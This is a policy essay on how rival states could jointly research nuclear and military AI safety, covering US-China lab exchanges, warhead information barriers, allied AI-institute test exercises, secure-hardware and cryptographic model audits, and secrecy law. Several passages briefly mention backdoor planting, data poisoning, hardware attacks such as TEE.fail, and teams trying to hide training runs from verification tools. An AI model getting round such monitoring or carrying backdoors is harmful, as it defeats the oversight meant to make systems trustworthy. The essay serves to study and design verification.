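American cooperation with China's weapons laboratories grew out of a friendship. Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist, and Ray Nix, an American who later worked at Los Alamos, were young researchers together in Copenhagen in the 1960s. After Washington and Beijing restored relations, Yang spent years arranging visits between Los Alamos and China's weapons programme. He had closer ties to the programme than his American hosts realised.

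Both sides treated the visits partly as a chance to gather intelligence. Agnew picked up rock cores at Lop Nur and gave them to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how the ground at Lop Nur carried seismic waves. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons sites. Three were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The Chinese asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker's hosts seemed candid when he visited the weapons laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994, but he did not know that they were testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week.

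The State Department approved a formal programme with China in July 1994. China's weapons scientists wanted to work on lasers, shock waves and computational physics, and were also interested in making weapons safer. Los Alamos believed that Chinese warheads were vulnerable to accidents because China relied on careful handling, whereas American designers had built safety into the weapon. But officials in Washington worried about espionage and China's links with Pakistan and North Korea. They limited the programme to subjects such as securing nuclear material, verification technology and export controls, and people from six government bodies supervised it.

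These limits protected American secrets but damaged the relationship. Hecker complains that the laboratories lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists they had set out to meet. The programme's most important event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies to protect nuclear material.

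That year a committee of the US House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox began to investigate China's acquisition of American missile and space technology, and it later extended the investigation to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. The New York Times reported that the theft had occurred at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

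A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah took a more measured view. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably saved time by doing so, but had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that laboratory contacts might be valuable for safety and urged a separate assessment of them. Hecker's account of the affair does not trace the leak to the exchange programme. He ran Los Alamos for most of the period, so he has an interest in not blaming the programme, but he does not play down the espionage or Lee's security violations.

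American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China cut off the American laboratories. When the Bush administration tried to revive the programme, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and no American official ever signed such a letter. The wording mattered in Beijing because the Cox Report had led many Chinese people, even relatives of the weapons scientists, to believe that those scientists owed their achievements to theft.

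Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped improve the security of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Some Chinese weapons specialists also took part in unofficial workshops with Stanford University, which Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*. The work concentrated on preventing nuclear terrorism, a danger that neither government blamed on the other. By July 2026, when experts met again at the training centre, rivalry had derailed official engagement even on nuclear security, according to the nonprofit NTI (2026).

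A critic could fairly say that the exchanges also helped China build a better weapons laboratory, and secrecy rules could hardly have prevented this because no one gave away a secret. Hecker believes China was less interested in American weapons data than in how American laboratories recruit scientists, organise research and check computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were right, because they improved security at Chinese sites and gave Americans a rare view of a secretive programme.

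### How an inspector can check a warhead without seeing inside

Warhead inspection is the clearest example of an experiment in which one side must prove something while hiding nearly everything else. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors will want to know that the objects they are shown are warheads and not empty cases. Measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium emits could confirm this, but a full measurement would also reveal how the weapon is made. R&D World describes the resulting conflict between a host who wants to protect this information and a monitor who may need it to confirm that the object is real.

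An information barrier puts a machine between the two. It works roughly like this:

1. Both sides agree on a question with a yes-or-no answer, for example whether the container holds plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as weapons usually do.
2. The host brings the object in a closed container.
3. A detector inside a shielded box records the gamma rays. Different isotopes emit gamma rays of different energies, so the relative strength of the signals gives the ratio.
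4. A simple computer in the same box compares the ratio with the agreed limit. It has no connection to the outside and no permanent memory.
5. A green light comes on for yes, or a red light for no.
6. The host switches the power off, which erases the measurement.

The inspector learns one fact from the green light, but the light is only as reliable as the box. The host will fear that a box built by the inspector contains a hidden chip that stores the gamma-ray data, while the inspector will fear that a box built by the host shows green for anything, perhaps after a secret signal. Examining the box afterwards does not solve the problem, because the host will not let the inspector take away a machine that has just measured a warhead.

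The two sides can design the box together, from simple parts that both understand, and then choose copies at random. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one to use and five others to take home and dismantle before the measurement. If the inspector can recognise a rigged box by taking it apart, the host's chances are poor:

| Rigged boxes out of ten | Chance that the inspector uses a rigged box and finds none | Chance that the inspector finds at least one |
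|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host's best strategy is to rig a single box, and even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. The weak point is the assumption that the inspector would recognise the tampering, so designers prefer old, simple electronics to a modern processor with billions of transistors.

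The United Kingdom and Norway tried much of this in the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007. British weapons specialists and Norwegian research institutes jointly built a prototype information barrier and rehearsed inspections. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what Britain may tell it about them, so the secrecy problem was real even though the two countries are allies. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, which showed the British what it is like to depend on somebody else's equipment. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, Britain played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

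The project showed that a state without nuclear weapons could help design an inspection without learning how to build a bomb. No government has yet used the equipment to enforce a treaty. The partners also had no reason to cheat each other, so the exercises could not show how well the method would work between enemies.

Other researchers have tried to keep the machine from ever recording the secret. SpaceWar's *Cryptographic technique that may have applicability to future nuclear disarmament agreements* describes an experiment in which they fired neutrons through arrangements of cubes that stood in for a warhead. Detectors on the far side formed a bubble when a neutron struck, and the researchers put bubbles in them beforehand. If 5,000 neutrons register when nothing is in the way and 2,000 get through a genuine warhead, the host secretly preloads the detector with about 3,000 bubbles. A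 genuine warhead then brings the total to 5,000, a number the inspector already knew. If a fake lets through 2,600, the total will be 5,600.

Neutron counts fluctuate at random, with a variance equal to their average. If the host always preloaded exactly 3,000 bubbles, the totals would vary only as much as a count of 2,000 does, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could work out the secret number from the spread. The host therefore has to vary the preload at random so that the total varies as much as a count of 5,000 would.

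An inspector can examine these detectors afterwards, since they contain nothing secret. The inspector must still check that the host used the same preload for every warhead, and can do so by choosing at random which detector goes with which object. The inspector also needs one warhead known to be genuine to compare the others with. MIT's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* (2018) describes a related method, in which the host lines up the weapon's plutonium core with a specially made object that has the opposite characteristics. These designs reduce, but do not eliminate, what the two sides must take on trust.

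### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

A lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger, but with AI, safety and performance are harder to separate. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, making it both better behaved and more capable. Drawing on the history of the locks, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) agrees that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer for its own security. However, it suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting. That would avoid the risk of helping a rival's AI advance, but it would exclude most of the research that SIPRI proposed.

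The nuclear problems also did not change over time. The 150-kiloton limit and the behaviour of granite were the same in 1988 as in 1974. The foreign ministers agreed in principle on a joint experiment in September 1987, and the first explosion took place eleven months later. In that time an AI company may replace its leading model more than once, and a joint finding about the old model may not apply to the new one. Rivals would do better to study testing methods, which they can reuse on the next model, than to certify any particular system.

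Governments controlled the nuclear locks, test sites and laboratories, so two governments could decide what to share, but much of the best AI belongs to companies, which have their own secrets and may not want to take part. Information barriers are also hard to adapt to AI. They work because two parties can understand every component of a simple box and agree on what a green light means. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, and there is no agreed threshold for calling one safe.

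In some ways, though, joint research on AI should be easier. American and Soviet weapons scientists had never worked together before 1988, but Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Two laboratories can also run the same experiment on the same public model for far less than $25 million, without visiting each other's test sites. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) likewise finds that the technology and the political setting create both opportunities and difficulties that did not exist in the Cold War.

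Joint research on military AI would need much the same political cover as these nuclear projects did. The 1988 experiment had the backing of both leaders and served a treaty that both governments said they wanted. The Chinese programme had the approval of a few senior officials but little support in Congress, so it could not withstand a spy scandal, even though nobody tied the scandal to it. To avoid disputes like the one over the general's letter, governments could put in writing what each side will share, why this is legal and what each expects to gain. They could do this at the start, because agreeing would be much harder after a scandal.

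Regular meetings between specialists also make cooperation possible when governments want it, though participants probably overrate them. Yang's friendship with an American physicist gave access that diplomats could not have secured, and the scientists who met in 1988 were ready to work together when the Soviet Union collapsed. RAND, writing about the locks, also concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But these contacts do little when governments don't want to cooperate. Hecker and his Chinese counterpart, Hu Side, both wanted to restart their programme in 2004 and could not.

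The best-supported lesson is to choose a narrow question. Both sides can check the answers to "How large was this explosion?" and "Is this weapons-grade plutonium?", and the people who asked these questions could list in advance what the measurements might reveal. With China, work on protecting nuclear material lasted, while the broader scientific partnership that both laboratories wanted never started. By this standard, making military AI safe is far too broad a goal, while finding out how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a model of a given size is about the right scope.

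## How joint research could run without revealing weapons

Researchers from rival states could study a narrow question such as data poisoning without showing each other a weapon, but they would still reveal something. The possible forms of joint work run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Form of work | What goes in | What comes out | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms | Definitions and public doctrine | A shared glossary | Which tasks a state is thinking of automating |
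| Exchanging published methods | Papers, code and test procedures | Methods that each side can use at home | Techniques that also improve a rival's models |
| Testing in parallel | A common procedure, which each state applies to its own systems | Private results, perhaps with a shared summary | Weak points, if anyone shares scores or logs |
| Surrogate problems | Invented or civilian data | Findings about methods | Real sensor limits, through the choice of cases |
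| Joint experiments | Staff, models and computers | Results that both sides watched being produced | Skills, and access that a partner could abuse |
| Research on verification | Knowledge of hardware, and attempts to cheat | Tools for checking claims about AI | How each side protects its data centres |

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as a claim that it passed a test. Verification comes last because the finished tools have to work on a rival's real machines. Early research on public models reveals much less.

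### Agreeing terms and exchanging published methods

Governments that promise human control may mean different things by it. Su and colleagues note that one state may have in mind a human *in* the loop, who must approve each action, and another a human *on* the loop, who watches and can step in. Two laboratories measuring whether operators can overrule a machine have to agree on the meaning first, or their results will not be comparable. A glossary is easy to write, but discussing the definitions can reveal which capabilities a state has considered. For example, a delegation that wants a very detailed definition of automatic retargeting has probably thought about building it.

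Published methods are also fairly safe to exchange, and many come from civilian AI. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public. Governments can therefore refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes.

Test methods, like other safety research, can also make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which began as a prompting trick and is now built into some models' instructions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute favours "selective disclosure", in which testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks.

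### What allied institutes learned from running the same tests

In parallel testing, each laboratory applies the same procedure to systems it does not have to show anyone. But friendly governments have found it hard to get matching results even when they test the same public model.

AI safety institutes (AISIs) are government bodies that test AI models. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's openly downloadable model Llama-3.1 405B, and their technical staff met every week. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The British and American teams put their statistical uncertainty at about half a percentage point, so chance could not explain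 the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States.

The teams shared their code and logs and found the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, where the teams deliberately used different instructions, the American score was more than 9 points higher than the British one.

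A larger exercise in July 2025, with nine participants, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of the participants ran hacking problems with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. They gave two models ten attempts at each problem. In one set of 79 problems, the models solved 49% and 57% of them in some attempts but not others. Two laboratories that each tried such a problem once could honestly report opposite results. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

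Even a correct score can mislead. In tests of whether agents leak private information, one model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that the model was worse at carrying out the malicious instructions in Farsi, not safer, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A military model could likewise pass a safety test because it was not yet able to carry out harmful instructions.

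Military laboratories could all begin by testing the same public model, exchanging logs to find out why their scores differed until the scores agreed. Only then would each laboratory apply the procedure to its own systems in private, because it could not send a rival the logs of a secret model. Agreement on the public model would at least show that the laboratories were running the same test.

The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has written part of such a procedure. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to grade answers the same way, but to adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the most it can do. The guide leaves out simulated attacks and most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, both of which armed forces would need to cover.

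The network also has little experience of rival states working together. Its only nuclear-armed members are the United States, the United Kingdom and France. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part.

### An invented example: two states study false alarms

A surrogate problem is an unclassified problem designed to have the same technical difficulty as a secret one without containing its data. The following example, including the states and all the numbers, is invented. Arvia and Belmar are nuclear-armed rivals. Both worry that their warning models might mistake harmless heat sources for missiles, and that adding another model as a check might not help.

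1. **They build a dataset.** Engineers from both states write a simulator of a fictional infrared satellite, using textbook physics and public records of civilian rocket launches. It produces 100,000 short scenes. A tenth contain a launch, and the rest contain wildfires, gas flares or sunlit clouds.

2. **They agree what counts as failure.** They will measure the share of launches a model misses and the share of harmless scenes that set off an alarm. They will also count the harmless scenes that fool both states' models, because cross-checking cannot catch those.

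3. **They train separate models.** Neither side sees the other's code. When the models are finished, each state publishes a fingerprint of its own, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the model.

4. **They exchange test cases.** Each state writes 500 harmless scenes that it expects to be difficult. Both run their models on all 1,000 and check the fingerprints, so nobody can quietly retrain a model after seeing the other side's cases.

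Arvia's model raises a false alarm on 40 scenes and Belmar's on 50. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on about

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2 scenes.

Both models are wrong on the same 20 cases. If Belmar's model had been checking Arvia's, it would have caught only 20 of the 40 false alarms, compared with 38 if the two models' errors had been independent.

The engineers look at the 20 scenes together. In 16 of them, sunlight on high cloud brightens at about the same rate as a rising rocket, a pattern that was almost absent from the training data. They add 5,000 scenes of this kind, retrain both models and write 1,000 new test cases. This time one model raises 30 false alarms and the other 40, with 6 in common. If their errors were independent, they would have about 1.2 in common, so the models still share some weakness.

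The two states do not yet know why their models make the same errors. The cause may be the simulator that both models learned from, but some scenes may also be hard for any model. To find out, each state could train another model on scenes from its own simulator. If the shared errors mostly disappeared, the common simulator probably caused them.

5. **They publish the methods.** The simulator, the test cases and the way of counting shared errors become public, so other states can use them too.

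6. **Each applies the lessons alone.** Arvia's military engineers count the shared errors of their real satellite and radar models on secret recordings. They might find a serious fault and repair it. Belmar never learns what they found, or whether they looked.

This would give both states a way to measure the shared failures that limit cross-checking, without either of them describing a real satellite.

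### Where the example breaks down

The cloud problem might exist only in the simulator. If the real satellites already filter out that kind of reflection, 5,000 extra scenes of it will not help. Models may also learn to recognise quirks in how the simulator draws a rocket, and then score well for reasons unrelated to missiles. The 2025 exercise had a similar limitation. Its agents used entirely synthetic tools, which prevented real damage but made the test less realistic.

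A more realistic surrogate reveals more about the real system. Suppose that Arvia's satellites cannot see a missile dimmer than 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 100. When Arvia asks engineers who work with those satellites to add some difficult launches to the tests, they choose values between 25 and 35 because they know that cases around 30 are hard. Belmar plots the brightness of Arvia's cases and sees the cluster. It now has a good idea of how dim a missile must be to escape detection, even though nobody in Arvia leaked a document.

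Both states could address this by drawing the brightness of test cases at random from the whole scale. They could also run the experiment at ten different sensor limits and publish all the results, so that each state can privately use the result for the limit closest to that of its own satellites. This multiplies the work, because ten values each for brightness, image sharpness and time between images make 1,000 combinations to test.

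States could also study a real civilian sensor whose specifications are already public. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carried only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect them before take-off. A civilian sensor would be safe to discuss, but it may not have the faults that matter most in a military one.

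The two states would benefit from knowing whether the surrogate resembles the real problem. Arvia could compare five training methods on the invented scenes, repeat the comparison on its secret data, and tell Belmar only whether the same method won. One "yes" would be weak evidence, because the same method would win by chance one time in five, and Arvia could lie. Several answers together could also reveal secrets. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of possibilities, so ten of them could narrow 1,024 possible sensor limits to one. The two states would therefore need to fix a very short list of questions in advance.

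Choosing who takes part involves the same trade-off. University researchers have few secrets to give away but may design the wrong test problem. Engineers from a real warning centre would know which problem to design, but a rival could learn a lot from their questions. A sensible compromise would be for university researchers to do the joint work, while military engineers at home check the test cases before the researchers share them abroad.

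### How Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to work out which research is safe for rivals to share, and they name four risks. Cooperation could speed up AI development everywhere, including the development of dangerous abilities. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other technology, for example if a study of AI cyberattacks required details of a country's own networks. And a hostile partner could use the project to do harm, by planting a backdoor or misusing shared computers.

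They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
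| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what the participants already know and require no access to a rival's systems. Bucknall and colleagues count company safety frameworks, standards for reporting incidents and protecting model weights, and joint reviews of the evidence as protocols. One such review, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. The main danger is that political pressure from governments weakens the science.

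Verification is almost as suitable for joint research because it tests an existing claim and does not have to uncover anything new. For example, confirming that a model learned from a particular dataset is verification, while finding out what data it learned from is evaluation. The parties can limit the work to claims they all know about. Verification research covers mathematical proofs about models, audits whose results outsiders can check, measurement of computer use, and ways to identify AI-generated media. Bucknall and colleagues also see a benefit in working jointly, since states are more likely to trust and use a tool they helped build. But an inspector who tests such a tool in a data centre might learn how the building is protected.

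Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A partner could use a research cluster built for safety experiments to train a dangerous model, though the other partners would be more likely to notice than if the training happened elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about general testing software, such as the British Inspect and Singaporean Moonshot programs that the institutes used.

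The risk of joint evaluations depends on the subject. Testing whether a model spreads false information requires no secrets, but testing whether it could help build a biological weapon requires expert knowledge that nobody wants to spread. Joint tests may also give a partner access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against joint work on evaluations or infrastructure, and think rivals could usefully study why evaluations give unreliable results.

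The ratings are preliminary judgements. They cover only risks, so an area can be rated safe to work on because it matters little. None of the paper's 22 authors lists an institution in China or Russia, and officials there might see the risks differently. But the reasoning behind the ratings is clear enough for others to check and adapt.

### What changes for military systems

The paper covers AI safety in general, and some of its reasoning does not apply to weapons. Verification seems safe when the claim being checked is already public, but a state may keep secret even whether its warning system uses AI. Evaluations become much riskier, because a good test of a warning model describes the attack the state expects and how that attack would appear in its sensor data. This risk is the reason for using surrogates.

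Protocols reveal less, because rivals can agree on how to count shared errors without saying which systems they will test. Incident reports are harder to share, because a report about a real military agent might reveal where it was operating.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody can measure whether an AI model will behave dangerously. They contrast this with a 1987 treaty under which inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They want states to agree which parts of a military AI system they could open to inspection, such as its weights, code, training data or logs. Few states would offer any of these for a nuclear system today, so methods that disclose none of them are attractive.

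### Testing a hidden model inside secure hardware

Many modern processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It does for AI models something like what an information barrier does for warheads. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

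1. The sealed area starts up with software that both sides have approved. The chip signs a statement identifying that software.
2. The model's owner sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted test. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
3. The test runs and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the score to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the system publishes it.
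5. Later users can check that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

The prototype was slow because its sealed area could use only an ordinary processor. It handled about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

Newer hardware has largely removed that problem. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of secure computing, reports that the think tank Pour Demain ran a model with about 744 billion parameters on sealed graphics processors. This added 33% to 38% in time or cost, even with tools attached for examining the model's inner workings.

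In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of this type. The Singaporean institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested one of the company's Gemini models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses. An article in Lawfare argues that a similar approach, which OpenMined piloted with the British institute and Anthropic, could work at scale today.

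That is plausible for a company and a regulator, but rival states would have more trouble. They would have to trust whoever made the chip, and the main suppliers of these chips are American. The state hosting the machine would also have physical access to it. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such keys, an attacker can make unprotected work on an Nvidia processor look protected. Intel (2025) replied that its protection already excluded physical attacks of this kind. A state that hosted the test could therefore steal the rival's questions or forge the result.

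The two states could put the machine in a neutral country and guard it together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a similar proposal for a jointly trusted cluster. But a military would then have to send its secret model abroad, which it is very unlikely to do.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The model's owner first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, called a commitment, and can't change the model afterwards without being caught. The owner then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed model gave the reported answers.

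Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* why checking such a proof takes so little work. A neural network's computation consists mostly of adding up enormous numbers of products. In a procedure called sumcheck, the checker sends the owner a series of random challenges instead of repeating the addition. If the total is false, the owner will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

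The owner has to do far more work. One system took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Another is closer to what rival states would want, because it proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. It took 131 seconds for one 512-token input on a model of the same size, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second. At that rate, a test with 1,000 inputs would take about 36 hours on one processor.

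The computing time needed for verification is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system, Attestable, with a reported speed of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking traces of the model's internal activity. Its guarantee is of a different kind because it relies on a statistical regularity: models with sufficiently different outputs also differ inside. Missile-warning models may also be much smaller than chatbots. A proof for GPT-2, an early and small language model, took 22 seconds on an ordinary server, so computing time is probably no longer the main obstacle for small models.

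Proofs about how a model was trained are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists them as still needing research and development. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of adapting a model takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Neither a proof nor a sealed chip shows that the state uses the model that passed. Belmar could prove that a committed model rejected 990 of Arvia's 1,000 false alarms and then run a different model in its warning centre. The fifth step of the prototype solves this for a chatbot, because each answer comes with a certificate. In a warning centre, the same step would require a live connection between a nuclear command system and a rival's checking software, which no state would accept.

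The score also reveals information about the model. If Arvia could repeat the test with new cases, it would gradually learn which signals deceive Belmar's model. In joint research, secure testing therefore seems better suited to commercial models and surrogates than to the systems on duty.

### Researching verification together

If states ever agreed to limit military AI, they would want to check that others complied. Rivals could research and build the tools for this before agreeing on any limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that such work would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's security.

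Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways to check what a data centre is doing. Three are technical:

- security features inside AI chips;
- taps that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use.

The other methods rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could use these methods fairly soon, though how well they would work is unclear. They expect that a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

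Some designs do not require all sides to trust the same complicated chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes a system in which network taps record what a data centre does and the owner commits to the records. Inspectors later pick some records at random and re-run the recorded computations on isolated computers. By the rule of three, if 1% of the records are false, a check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, even if there are millions in total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all the traffic into and out of a cluster for such checks.

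A joint experiment could test these ideas on a small cluster running public models. One country's team would try to hide a forbidden training run, the other team would try to find it, and then they would swap roles. Both would learn which tricks work. A state that planned to cheat later might keep its best trick to itself, so success in the experiment would not prove the method secure.

However, these methods fit nuclear warning poorly. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, while a state could train a small warning model on a few machines that no inspector would notice. Location is also a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because inspectors at those sites might see other secrets. The computers that run a state's missile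 warning are likely to be at such sites.

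## Secrecy law, classification and company secrets

Surrogate problems keep secret data out of an experiment, but someone has to know whether the invented problem resembles the real one. The people with that knowledge work for governments and arms companies, and many of them could go to prison for sharing it with a rival state. University researchers have more freedom, but export law can apply even to a conversation with a foreign colleague. Armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies, so a government that wants to share a finding about a model may not own that model.

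### What states keep secret

A missile-warning system involves at least five kinds of secret, each useful to an enemy and to a safety researcher:

| Secret | What an enemy could do with it | What researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor performance | Design missiles or decoys that the sensor misreads | A way to check that an invented problem is realistic |
| Failure records | Imitate a known fault, or attack while it lasts | The true rate and causes of errors |
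| Training data | Learn what kind of attack the state expects, and choose another | A way to predict which events the model will find unfamiliar |
| Procedures | Work out how long crews need to respond | A realistic test of whether people can catch an error |
| Whether the system uses AI at all | Look for weaknesses typical of learned models | Knowledge of which systems need the research |

There are sound military reasons for all five. But the officials who classify documents also have an incentive to withhold them, because they will get the blame if they release something that helps an enemy, but not if they withhold something that might have helped a researcher.

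### How classification hides near misses

Civil aviation became safer partly because investigators publish what went wrong, in reports every manufacturer can read. A researcher studying false alarms in nuclear warning systems would want similar records of what the screen showed, what the raw data showed, how long the crew took to reject the alarm and what convinced them. Nearly all of this is secret. The Soviet Union concealed the 1983 alarm, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Much of what is known about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 comes from Congress and its auditors, who had the authority to request information about them.

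Civilian AI has a milder version of the problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and that undisclosed incidents may also be crucial for estimating risk.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing records matter. Suppose a researcher finds no public report of a serious false alarm in a certain country over ten years. If every such alarm became public, the rule of three would let the researcher say with 95% confidence that they happen less than 0.3 times a year. If only one alarm in ten becomes public, the limit rises to

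3 / (10 × 0.1) = 3 a year.

The same lack of reports is then compatible with ten times as many alarms. Outsiders don't know what share of alarms becomes public, so they cannot correct for the unreported ones.

Governments eventually declassify some records, but a delay of several decades makes them useful mainly to historians, because engineers will have replaced any AI model involved many times by then. A better compromise might be to publish yearly counts of alarms, sorted by broad cause. Senators Hart and Goldwater did something like this in 1980 when they counted the conferences at American command posts. Their count showed researchers how often the conferences took place without revealing how well any sensor worked.

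### American nuclear secrets

American law has a special category for nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium and their use for energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition makes no exception for information that scientists work out for themselves.

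The sensitivity of a satellite's sensor is probably not Restricted Data, since it isn't information about a weapon, though ordinary military classification would protect it. Procedures for ordering a launch come closer to the definition of Restricted Data.

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* section bans exchanging Restricted Data with other nations until enforceable international safeguards exist against the destructive use of atomic energy. Congress wrote exceptions that benefit allies most. The provisions after the *Access to Restricted Data* section let the president share even weapons information with a country that has made substantial progress on nuclear weapons and contributes materially to mutual defence. The United Kingdom has received such information since 1958, but Russia and China do not qualify.

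Since 1994 a further exception has allowed the president to share data with any nation, including a rival, for four purposes:

- controlling and accounting for nuclear material;
- controlling and accounting for nuclear weapons;
- verifying a treaty;
- setting international standards for classifying nuclear data.

The president must find that sharing would promote the security of both countries without unreasonable risk, and the two governments need a formal agreement. Research on warning systems is not among the listed purposes. A lawyer might argue that preventing an unauthorised launch helps to "control" weapons, but the word seems to refer to guarding and counting them. A treaty limiting AI in nuclear command would offer a firmer basis, because researchers could ask for the data they needed to verify compliance.

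In 1992 Congress also added a provision that let the president publish data on the American stockpile if the former Soviet states agreed to publish theirs. Congress removed that provision in the 1994 law that added the four purposes.

The government can also declassify a fact, which releases it to everyone. The Energy and Defense departments jointly decide whether to declassify data mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, and the president decides if they disagree. A president who wanted joint research could therefore release a few necessary facts without asking Congress to change the law.

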